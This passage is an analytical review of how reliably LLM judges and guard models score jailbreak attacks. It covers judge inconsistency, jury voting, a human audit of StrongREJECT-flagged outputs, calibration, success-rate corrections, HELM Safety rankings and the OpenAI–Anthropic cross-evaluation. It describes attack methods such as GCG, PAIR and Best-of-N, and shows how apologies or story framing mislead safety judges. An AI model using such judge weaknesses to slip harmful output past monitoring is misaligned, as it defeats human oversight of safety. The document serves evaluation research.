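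On HarmBench, the judges made the fewest errors on longer versions of responses, giving the expected verdict 77 per cent of the time. On FORTRESS, they scored 65 per cent on longer versions and 73 per cent on shorter ones. They did worse on responses rewritten to reverse the correct label, scoring 63 per cent on HarmBench and 50 per cent on FORTRESS. They scored 83 per cent on exact copies of FORTRESS responses, so they often failed to change their verdict when the correct answer changed. Some of the rewrites may also have failed to reverse the label, as the editing model's trouble with AgentHarm suggests.

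These scores do not isolate the effect of each change, because the harness compares the judge's verdict with the expected label, not with its verdict on the original. A judge that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero on exact copies. Something like this seems to have happened on HarmBench, where Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected verdict on only 38 per cent of exact copies but on 93 per cent of responses in one of the formatting tests. Odd formatting is unlikely to make a text so much easier to judge, so the gap probably comes from the choice of items or from how expected labels were assigned in each test. The abstract on the ICLR conference website calls the experiments preliminary.

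### Repeated runs of the same judge

A judge run at temperature 0 can give different answers when the run is repeated, although researchers often assume it cannot. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 per cent of its votes between repeated runs, and only Mixtral changed none. They attribute the changes partly to the way providers group incoming requests, which slightly alters the order of calculations. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, so they can change a vote only when the judge assigns nearly equal probability to two answers.

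The changed votes mostly cancelled out. No win rate moved by more than 0.6 points, compared with the 15 points that an apology could add. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for conversations with images, similarly found that most models' average scores hardly changed when the same responses were scored three times. Individual verdicts can still be unstable when the average is stable, and this matters more if a single verdict determines whether to block a response.

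Current models still vary between runs, and the rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), a comparison that includes GPT-6 Astra, language-model judges changed 4.0 to 8.6 per cent of their decisions on unchanged safety cases, while Llama Guard 3 changed none on one of the tasks. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on general tests of answer quality. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13 per cent of items, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about 5 per cent there and nearly 10 per cent elsewhere. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 5 per cent of items overall, but all the disagreement came from roughly one item in eight, where the rate was about 40 per cent.

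Repeated runs of a judge can often disagree about a borderline response. Suppose a judge flags a response as harmful with probability 0.6 on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that one of two runs flags it and the other does not is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Now suppose a researcher runs the judge five times and takes the majority verdict. The probability that at least three of the five runs flag the response is

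10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Two separate majorities of five would still disagree about 43 per cent of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32), and even majorities of 25 would disagree 26 per cent of the time. Majority voting helps far more in clearer cases. If the judge flags a response with probability 0.9, two single runs disagree 18 per cent of the time and two majorities of five disagree less than 2 per cent of the time.

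Published flip rates are not always comparable, because researchers define them differently. Ayyagari counts disagreements between pairs of runs, so the borderline response would have a flip rate of 48 per cent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the majority, which would be 40 per cent for the same response. By that measure, two small OpenAI models had an average flip rate of 13.6 per cent over 50 runs at the default temperature. It took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95 per cent probability. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality, so the flip rate would probably be lower on an ordinary mixture of pairs.

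### Why voting does not remove a shared bias

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs favours the answer that the judge gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a judge flags a harmful response with probability 0.9, but only with probability 0.3 if the response opens with an apology. The judge misses the apologising version 70 per cent of the time in a single run, and 84 per cent of the time by a majority of five. If the apology had lowered the probability only to 0.6, voting would have reduced the misses from 40 to 32 per cent.

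The same applies to a jury of different models if most of them share the bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a jury of the larger models, a jury of the smaller ones, and a hand-picked jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All three agreed with people on 70 or 71 per cent of pairs, about as often as the best single judge. The hand-picked jury was the most robust, but apologies and order still affected it.

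The jury members' scores help explain why. In the identical-text test, Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, so the jury favoured an apology mainly when both other members did. Their net win rates were 66 and 46 per cent. If neither ever preferred the version without the apology, both would have chosen the apology in at least 12 per cent of comparisons (66 + 46 − 100) and at most 46 per cent. The jury was better able to offset order bias, because Llama 3 70B favoured the first response and Claude 3 Sonnet the second by similar amounts. No member disfavoured apologies strongly enough to offset the others' preference for them.

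The researchers also chose these three judges partly for their results on the same artifacts and then tested the jury on the same data, so its advantage over the other two juries could be smaller on new responses.

Work on other tasks is another reason to expect only modest gains from juries. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. On AgentHarm, the best jury of three that Dev and colleagues could form made 3 errors on the 32 records, as many as GPT-4o or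 Llama 4 Maverick made alone.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest two other remedies, which they did not test. A developer could ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of asking which response is safer. Or the developer could let the judge reason step by step before answering, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had instructed it not to do.

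## A human audit of outputs that a metric had flagged

Consistency tests measure how easily a metric's verdict changes, but not how many of the responses behind a published attack success rate are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 paper also in the ICML 2026 programme, reports a human audit of 6,642 responses that attacks had drawn from four models. A version of StrongREJECT had flagged all of them as harmful, but the reviewers judged only 22 per cent of them harmful. On a balanced selection of the same responses, four other metrics were barely better than chance at telling harmful from harmless. That comparison with chance applies to responses that a similar metric has already flagged, not to model output in general.

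### The sample and the labels

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's test set of 400 and sent them to Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods: direct requests repeated many times, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. GCG-REINFORCE uses feedback from a metric to guide its search, so it may settle on text that the metric wrongly flags as harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even rare false alarms have many chances to occur. The researchers classify PAIR as working without such feedback, although they describe a safety judge guiding its revisions.

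The fine-tuned StrongREJECT model scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept those above 0.5. They labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and workers on the platform Labelbox who had passed a ten-example quiz labelled another 4,272. The total of 6,642 matches the ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the figure of 6,442 in one passage of the March version is probably a misprint.

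The researchers used a five-level scale on which level 1 is an explicit refusal, level 2 is a response that seems to engage but redirects the conversation or avoids complying, and levels 3 and above count as harmful. The labellers rated compliance and ignored accuracy, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. The audit therefore can't show whether StrongREJECT overrates detailed but false answers. Even though the labellers counted useless attempts as harmful, they judged only 22 per cent of the flagged responses harmful. The scale has no level for responses in which the model misreads the request. Best-of-N's random changes to characters are likely to cause such misreadings, so levels 1 and 2 probably contain many of these responses.

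The March version reports 1,437 harmful responses (78 per cent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 per cent), but the percentages are reversed relative to the counts. The counts are almost certainly right, because the researchers also report that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5. The top three levels can therefore hold at most three fifths of the total, so harmful responses cannot make up 78 per cent.

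To check the workers' labels, the researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of them on whether the response was harmful. If each label had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either direction, about 19 per cent of the responses labelled harmful would be harmless, because harmful responses are the minority. A perfect metric would then score only about 90 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each label, but the four metrics scored far below that.

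### Attack, model and data shift

The researchers attribute the poor scores to three kinds of distribution shift. Attack shift occurs when an attack distorts a response so much that it no longer resembles the harmful text used to train and validate the metric. Model shift occurs when a metric validated on one model's responses is applied to responses in another model's style. The researchers use "data shift" to mean that some subjects are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda may be harder than explicit violence. Data shift is partly just a difference in difficulty, since HarmBench's developers validated their classifier on the same collection of requests.

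The four metrics were the guard models Aegis Guard and Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier, and JailJudge, a model built to judge jailbreaks. The researchers took 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each of the 20 combinations of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. HarmBench's classifier, which had agreed with people on 93 per cent of its developers' own set, got 45 per cent right on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58 per cent on the larger Gemma's. Among Llama's responses, those to direct requests were some of the hardest to classify. Direct requests contain no adversarial text that could garble an answer, so attack shift can't explain the low score.

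The gap between 45 and 58 per cent is less certain than it looks. An average combination has about 137 responses, which would give 95 per cent confidence intervals of 37 to 53 per cent and 50 to 66 per cent. The researchers also picked these two results as examples from a grid of 80.

A metric with a badly placed cut-off can score 50 per cent even if its scores are informative. To check for this, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and 0.5 means chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. With about 137 responses, the margin of error is roughly 0.1, so the lowest value is indistinguishable from chance and the highest is somewhat better. Moving the cut-off would therefore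 not have helped much.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence for model shift, without the StrongREJECT filter. It divided HarmBench's human-labelled responses by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60 per cent on Llama 2's responses to 91 per cent on Starling's. For HarmBench's own classifier, the range was 71 to 100 per cent. Eight of the nine guard models did worst on Llama 2's responses. Llama 2 seldom complied, which may partly explain this, because F1 tends to fall when harmful responses are rare, even if a metric's error rates stay the same. Some of the groups were also small.

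The audit's researchers also tracked responses over each attack's search. People rated the later responses no more harmful than the early ones, and the metrics classified them no more accurately. The researchers suggest that attacks may therefore be optimizing for noise in the metrics. But they looked only at responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. An attack that raised the rate of harmful responses from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 10 would show no progress on this measure if the flagged responses were equally harmful throughout. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this filtering probably explains why harmfulness was already fairly high at the start of the search.

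### How the filter affects the scores

Every response in the audit has a StrongREJECT score above 0.5, so a metric that gave the same classifications as StrongREJECT would flag them all. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, it would misclassify all the harmless ones, and its accuracy would be exactly 50 per cent, however accurate it was on unfiltered responses.

The audit's figures of 22 per cent precision and 50 per cent accuracy are both compatible with a metric that does well in ordinary validation, as long as harm is rare among the attempts. In an invented example, an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 326 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/416, or 22 per cent. Yet it classifies 90 per cent of the harmful responses and 97 per cent of the harmless ones correctly, an average of about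 93 per cent. If people then labelled the 416 flagged responses and drew 90 harmful and 90 harmless ones, a metric with the same verdicts would score 50 per cent on them, because it would classify all 180 as harmful.

All four metrics measure much the same thing as StrongREJECT, though not exactly, so the filter will have removed most of the easy cases for each of them. The filter affects the AUROC in a similar way. Height is a good predictor of who in the general population could play professional basketball, but a much weaker predictor of which professional is best, because teams have already selected for height.

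In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026), an independent researcher, tested six metrics without that filter on two sets of human-labelled responses. On 400 responses to five attacks, HarmBench's classifier was right 88.3 per cent of the time and StrongREJECT's rubric 89.5 per cent. The other set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. None is a refusal, and human labellers judged 73 to be successful attacks. Labelling every response safe would score 78 per cent on this set. StrongREJECT scored 93 per cent, and the published accuracy and F1 imply that 65 of the 80 responses it flagged were real successes, a precision of 81 per cent. HarmBench's classifier came third. Metrics can therefore do better than guessing even when none of the responses are refusals.

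Mu's results don't fully answer the audit's findings. They cover outputs from older models such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, and neither set includes Best-of-N, the attack that makes the most attempts. Mu also ran the StrongREJECT rubric on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which may be more accurate than the small fine-tuned version in the audit. Each set comes from a project proposing its own metric, although neither project had a stake in HarmBench or StrongREJECT.

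The audit does establish that the four metrics are poor at checking whether the responses StrongREJECT flags are harmful. Suppose a second metric flags 60 per cent of the harmful responses in the audit and 50 per cent of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 55 per cent on a balanced set. Keeping only the responses that both metrics flag would raise precision from 22 to 25 per cent but discard two fifths of the harmful responses.

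The filter also excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. Because nobody labelled responses scored 0.5 or below, the audit can't measure StrongREJECT's false negative rate or credit another metric for catching harm that StrongREJECT missed. The researchers argue that most attempts end in obvious refusals and that labelling them would waste the budget. They have a point, because even if a random sample of 300 unflagged responses from the example above contained no harm, it would show only that the rate of missed harm is probably below 1 per cent. One per cent of the 9,584 unflagged responses is 96, more than the filter caught. Labelling only the unflagged responses that score just below the cut-off or that another metric flags would cost less.

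### Unanimous and confident errors

When several metrics agree on a verdict, it is tempting to treat it as settled. The researchers tested this with a measure they call the Judge Concordance score. For a response *x*, let *p* be the share of metrics that label it harmful. The score is

S(x) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where a term counts as 0 if its share is 0. With four metrics, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a split of three to one scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The measure therefore treats a single dissent as almost as bad as a tie.

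On several requests, the metrics agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging the metrics' scores didn't help, since for Llama 3.1 8B the averages had no clear correlation with the human ratings. Juries don't correct mistakes that their members share, and they had also failed to remove the bias towards apologies.

The filter probably contributed to this result too. The researchers balanced harmful and harmless responses within each combination of model and attack, but apparently not within each request. Metrics that share StrongREJECT's criteria will agree that all the flagged responses to a request are harmful, so they will be wrong every time if the responses are all harmless and right every time if they are all harmful. If this explanation is correct, the metrics' accuracy on a request depends on the share of its flagged responses that are harmful,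 and that share can't be inferred from agreement among similar metrics.

A guard model's confidence might seem a better guide than agreement. Most guard models produce a verdict as a single word, and the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word serve as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure this, Liu and colleagues sorted verdicts into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

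ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

For example, suppose a guard model gives 80 verdicts with 95 per cent confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 verdicts with 65 per cent confidence, of which 13 are right. Accuracy is 75 per cent in the first band, 20 points below the confidence, and 65 per cent in the second, equal to the confidence. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 per cent.

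Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 per cent confidence. For verdicts on responses, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4 per cent for MD-Judge to 28.0 per cent for HarmBench's classifier, with Llama Guard 3 at 24.0 per cent. The researchers regard an ECE above 10 per cent as poor. A developer who sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the errors.

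Miscalibration can also be underconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent and an ECE of 34.9 per cent, which Liu and colleagues cite as a warning about its reliability. With that F1, at most 13.4 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 21 points of the 34.9 must therefore come from underconfidence, where verdicts were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

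Liu and colleagues also found one likely reason that guard models flag harmless responses. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced each response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63 per cent after safe prompts and 16 per cent after unsafe ones, so its rating of the response depended heavily on the prompt. Every request in the audit was harmful, so a guard model with this tendency would flag many harmless answers.

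Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on responses for eight of the nine models and raised it for MD-Judge. The reductions were usually only a few points, such as from 24.0 to 22.0 for Llama Guard 3. Temperature scaling makes confidence less extreme but doesn't change any verdicts, so it can't improve accuracy.

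### Correcting an attack success rate for precision

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule under which an attack succeeds on a request if the metric flags any of its responses, up to a set maximum number of responses. False alarms therefore accumulate when an attack makes many attempts.

In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment, repetition alone raised the measured success rate. When they sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, the rate was zero by both a search for refusal phrases and a Qwen3 judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, it rose to 100 per cent by the phrase search and 50 per cent by the Qwen3 judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Llama 2 may well have complied with some requests, but they had no human labels to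 confirm it. If the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent per response would be enough to produce its 50 per cent figure without any harmful responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the metric's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. Suppose the metric gives attack A a success rate of 90 per cent with 20 per cent precision, and attack B a success rate of 50 per cent with 60 per cent precision. The corrected rates are 18 and 30 per cent, so B is the stronger attack. The paper highlights a similar reversal, in which Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

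The correction needs a separate precision for each attack and model, since precision depends on how often the model really complies. It also implicitly assumes that each request counted as a success has only one flagged response. If there are several, only one has to be harmful for the attack to have worked. When each flagged response is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At the audit's overall precision of 22 per cent, that chance is 22 per cent for one flagged response and about 92 per cent for ten. A reported success rate of 80 per cent would then correct to 18 per cent with one flagged response per request and 73 per cent with ten.

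For this reason the researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. However, responses to the same request aren't independent. If a request leads a model to write something that looks harmful but isn't, the metric is likely to flag responses to that request repeatedly. The table compares independent errors with an invented case of clustered errors, in which a flagged response has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful for a fifth of the requests and a 5 per cent chance for the rest. The average precision is 22 per cent in both columns.

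| Flagged responses to a request | Chance that at least one is harmful, errors independent | The same, errors clustered by request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 31% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% |
| 10 | 92% | 52% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |

In the extreme case, the flagged responses to any one request are either all harmful or all harmless, and the chance stays at 22 per cent however many responses are flagged. The metrics' accuracy in the audit differed widely between requests, which suggests considerable clustering. The problem is worse for attacks that make very many attempts. If a model never complies with a request and the metric wrongly flags one response in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will produce about ten flagged responses, all harmless. Having people label a few responses to each request would reveal such cases, but collecting more flagged responses from the same metric would not.

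Multiplying by precision also ignores missed harm. ShieldGemma's errors in the test by Eiras and colleagues would have turned a true success rate of 50 per cent into a reported 30. Multiplying by its precision gives 25 per cent, which is further from the truth. A full correction for single responses divides by recall as well:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

For ShieldGemma, this gives 0.30 × 0.83 / 0.50, or 50 per cent. The audit can't measure recall, so its corrected rates are less reliable as estimates of how often the models complied than as evidence that some attacks look stronger than they are.

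### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

The researchers built two datasets from their labels. For ReliableBench, they kept the 41 of the 100 requests on which the metrics were most accurate on average. This raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. The starting figure is 57 per cent in the main text of the March version but 53 per cent in a figure caption, and the ICML abstract gives neither. The researchers also describe ReliableBench as a set on which judges strongly agree, but their own work on concordance shows that agreement is a different criterion from accuracy.

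Some of the gain comes from selecting requests after seeing how accurately the metrics judged them. Each request has about 27 responses in the balanced set, so the metrics' accuracy on it varies by chance. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, picking the best 41 would raise average accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how often the four metrics err on the same responses. The researchers checked that the chosen requests were easier to judge across models and attacks, but they apparently used the same labels for this check as for the selection. The selection may also favour requests whose flagged responses are mostly harmful, because any metric that flags nearly everything does well on them.

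Keeping only requests that metrics judge well also changes what a benchmark measures. The researchers warn that current evaluations may already lean towards harms that are easy to classify and overlook subtler or more serious ones. ReliableBench favours easily classified harms by design. If the 59 discarded requests include most of those for propaganda, for example, a model that readily writes propaganda could get an excellent score. The set could still be useful for comparing two attacks with less noise, although three in ten verdicts on its 41 requests are still wrong. A good result on it doesn't show that a model is safe on the rest of HarmBench.

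JudgeStressTest is a collection of 971 hard cases for testing new metrics, each a response that at most one of the four metrics classified correctly. They probably come from the balanced set of 2,746 responses, in which case they make up 35 per cent of it. If the four metrics were each 55 per cent accurate and made independent errors, only 24 per cent of responses would be such cases, so the metrics tend to fail on the same responses. The researchers also checked this more directly by testing each metric on responses that the other three had all misclassified. Three of the metrics, which were 51 to 59 per cent accurate on the full set, classified only 17 to 30 per cent of these responses correctly.

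Anyone who uses JudgeStressTest to compare metrics should leave out the original four. Their average score on it can't exceed 25 per cent, because it includes only responses that at most one of them judged correctly. A new metric that guessed at random would score about 50 per cent and seem at least twice as good.

JudgeStressTest may also contain many of the audit's labelling mistakes, since accurate metrics will appear to be wrong on responses that a human mislabelled. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, as assumed earlier, the balanced set contains about 275 mistakes, which could make up as much as 28 per cent of JudgeStressTest. Having a second person label its 971 responses without seeing the first labels would show how many mistakes there are.

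## How the choice of metric changes a safety assessment

The effect of a metric's errors on a published harm rate depends on how much harm there really is. If a share *t* of a model's responses is harmful, the metric catches a share 1 − FNR of those and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others:

measured rate = t × (1 − FNR) + (1 − t) × FPR

The next few examples use invented models, but the classifiers' error rates are those that Eiras and colleagues measured on unaltered responses. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's responses are harmful. HarmBench's classifier would correctly flag 4.4 per cent of all responses (0.05 × 0.88) and wrongly flag 20.9 per cent (0.95 × 0.22), giving a measured harm rate of about 25 per cent. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would each give about 16 per cent, and ShieldGemma 12 per cent. ShieldGemma comes closest to the true rate, even though it misses half of the harmful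 responses, because safe responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1 and it raises the fewest false alarms.

The same formula can be written as

measured rate = FPR + t × (1 − FNR − FPR)

In this form, the FPR is the harm rate that a perfectly safe model would appear to have. The bracketed term is how many points the measured rate rises for each point of real harm. It is 0.86 for WildGuard, 0.84 for Llama Guard 3, 0.66 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.40 for ShieldGemma.

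These metrics therefore make improvements look small. If a developer halved a model's harm rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the harm rate measured by HarmBench's classifier would fall from 28.6 to 25.3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need about 2,800 responses from each version of the model, compared with about 430 with a perfect metric.

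### Reversed rankings

If the bracket is positive and both models have the same error rates, the more harmful model will also have the higher measured rate, apart from sampling error. The order can reverse if the error rates differ. The table compares a model that answers plainly and is harmful 20 per cent of the time with one that answers in stories and is harmful 30 per cent of the time. The second model's error rates come from the responses that Eiras and colleagues had rewritten as stories.

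| Metric | Plain model, truly 20% harmful | Story model, truly 30% harmful | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 35% | 29% | Reversed |
| ShieldGemma | 18% | 12% | Reversed |
| WildGuard | 29% | 31% | Correct |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 42% | Correct |

HarmBench's classifier would give the two models the same score only if the story model produced harmful outputs 42 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the plain model. Llama Guard 3 ranks the two models correctly but widens the gap between them from 10 points to 13, because it had more false alarms on stories.

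Each error rate is based on only 50 responses, so some of the differences between styles, including Llama Guard 3's extra false alarms, could be due to chance. A model that naturally writes stories might also produce different text from a model told to rewrite someone else's answer. The table therefore shows how error rates of this size can change a safety assessment, but it doesn't show how any real pair of models would score.

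### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for *t* gives an estimate of the true rate:

t = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. For the first example above, it gives (0.253 − 0.22) / 0.66 = 0.05, which is correct. Unlike multiplying an attack success rate by precision, it also accounts for missed harm.

The correction requires accurate error rates. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 11 of 50 safe responses, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 35 per cent for its false positive rate (FPR). If the measured rate were 25.3 per cent, an FPR of 13 per cent would imply a true rate of roughly one in six, while an FPR of 35 per cent would give a negative corrected rate. A negative result is a sign that the error rates came from unsuitable data or too small a sample, and replacing it with zero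 would hide the problem.

The correction is unstable when the metric is weak, because it divides by 1 − FNR − FPR. On a balanced test set, accuracy is 1 − (FNR + FPR)/2, so for a metric with 55 per cent accuracy the divisor is only 0.10. An error of one point in the measured rate then becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. At 50 per cent accuracy the divisor is zero, and the measured rate contains no information about the true rate.

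The correction can also make a reversed ranking worse. If a researcher corrected the HarmBench classifier's results for both models in the table using its error rates for plain responses, the plain model's corrected rate would be 20 per cent, which is its true rate. But the story model's would be (0.29 − 0.22) / 0.66, or about 11 per cent, when its true rate is 30 per cent. The plain model would seem almost twice as harmful as the story model, even though it is safer.

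A more reliable method is to have people label a random sample of each model's own responses, including some that the metric did not flag. For the story model, they would find about 66 per cent of the flagged responses and 15 per cent of the unflagged ones harmful. This gives an estimate of 0.29 × 0.66 + 0.71 × 0.15, or about 30 per cent, without using error rates from another dataset. However, labelling enough responses is expensive, especially when harm among the unflagged ones is so rare that a small sample would contain none.

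### HELM Safety and the weight of one benchmark

Before *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), developers chose their own safety tests. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. *HELM Safety* ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models to make safety scores comparable. A language model scores the responses on four of them. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and needs no judge.

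Two evaluations can use the same benchmark but different metrics. The original HarmBench evaluation by Mazeika and colleagues applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses their own Llama 2 13B classifier, while HELM's current version sends the requests directly and uses a different classifier. Two published HarmBench scores for one model can therefore differ even if the model behaves identically. According to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* entry, two people and a GPT-4 judge originally labelled XSTest responses on a four-level scale, whereas Kaiyom and colleagues list a score for helpfulness and harmfulness from a language model.

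HELM's scores affect developers' reputations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) uses them as an indicator for rating AI companies. The table shows its scores from November 2025, where 1 is the best possible. The last row is the average without HarmBench.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
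| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Average of all five | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Average of the other four | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, and the six models are hard to tell apart without it. The ranking therefore depends mostly on one set of requests and the classifier that grades the answers. Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.98 to 0.40, because the classifier would have to misgrade more than half of one model's answers but almost none of the other's.

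The order of the top two models is much less certain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same total on the other four benchmarks, so GPT-5 ranks first only because of its six-point lead on HarmBench. A classifier could produce a gap of that size if it mistook Claude's style of refusal for compliance more often than GPT-5's. There is no evidence that HELM's classifier did this, but OpenAI had reported this kind of error in its own grader a few months earlier.

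### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. One of OpenAI's tests was StrongREJECT v2 (OpenAI, 2025), based on the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. Each model received 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations, such as translations, encoded text and instructions not to apologise. An automatic grader gave every response a "badness" score.

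Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reviewed a large selection of the errors by hand and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which had misjudged every model but had misjudged the two Claude models more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clearly weaker after the review.

In one example, a landlord who despises families with babies, old people and people with disabilities asks what to tell prospective tenants while staying within anti-discrimination law. Sonnet 4 said it would not give advice on discriminating and then listed lawful criteria, which the grader counted as successful resistance. Opus 4 went straight to lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and told the landlord to apply them uniformly. The grader counted this as a failure. Both answers are harmless, so the difference in score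 came from the opening refusal. OpenAI says such errors typically occur when a model declines or redirects a request in a more nuanced way instead of refusing bluntly.

The main score, Goodness@0.1, probably magnified these errors. It is the average of 1 minus badness over the most harmful 10 per cent of jailbreak attempts. If the grader's own scores are used to choose that tenth, its false alarms will collect there. Suppose two models each give 12 harmful responses in 1,200 attempts, and the grader gives all of these a badness of 1. It also wrongly gives 12 safe responses from the first model and 48 from the second a badness of 1. Every other response gets 0. The overall flagged rates are 2 and 5 per cent, but the scores over the worst 120 attempts are 1 − 24/120 = 0.80 and 1 − 60/120 = 0.50. False alarms alone therefore create a gap of 3 percentage points in the flagged rate and 0.30 in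 Goodness@0.1.

OpenAI's conclusion is credible partly because it favours a competitor, but it is not a corrected measurement. OpenAI gives no count of the grader's errors, and a review of apparent failures would not reveal harmful answers that the grader had passed as safe. The human reviewers also applied OpenAI's view of harm. For instance, OpenAI lists two Claude responses as failures because of how they answer a question about the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past". Both describe segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience in general terms, much as a school history book might. A reviewer with a different policy could reasonably call them safe, which would raise Claude's score further.

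High scores did not always reflect good safeguards. The Claude models resisted some requests in low-resource languages, but OpenAI thought this was because the models had not understood the requests. A metric that labels those responses harmless is correct about the text, but the score overstates how well the model would resist once it learned the language.

For Anthropic's half of the exercise described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had one Claude model play the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones for each audit. Claude Opus 4 scored the results and could not see which model it was scoring unless the model identified itself. On cooperation with misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the Claude models, while o3 did about as well or better.

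A Claude judge that strongly favoured Claude would probably not have rated o3 so well, although it may still have a milder preference. The researchers say that automated scoring of such long and unusual conversations is not completely reliable. They were most confident in the scores for serious misuse. They published no numbers for strategic deception and self-preservation because the judge often had difficulty tracing the consequences of a model's actions. They also warn that absolute scores mean little, since these depend on which behaviours the simulated user happened to probe.

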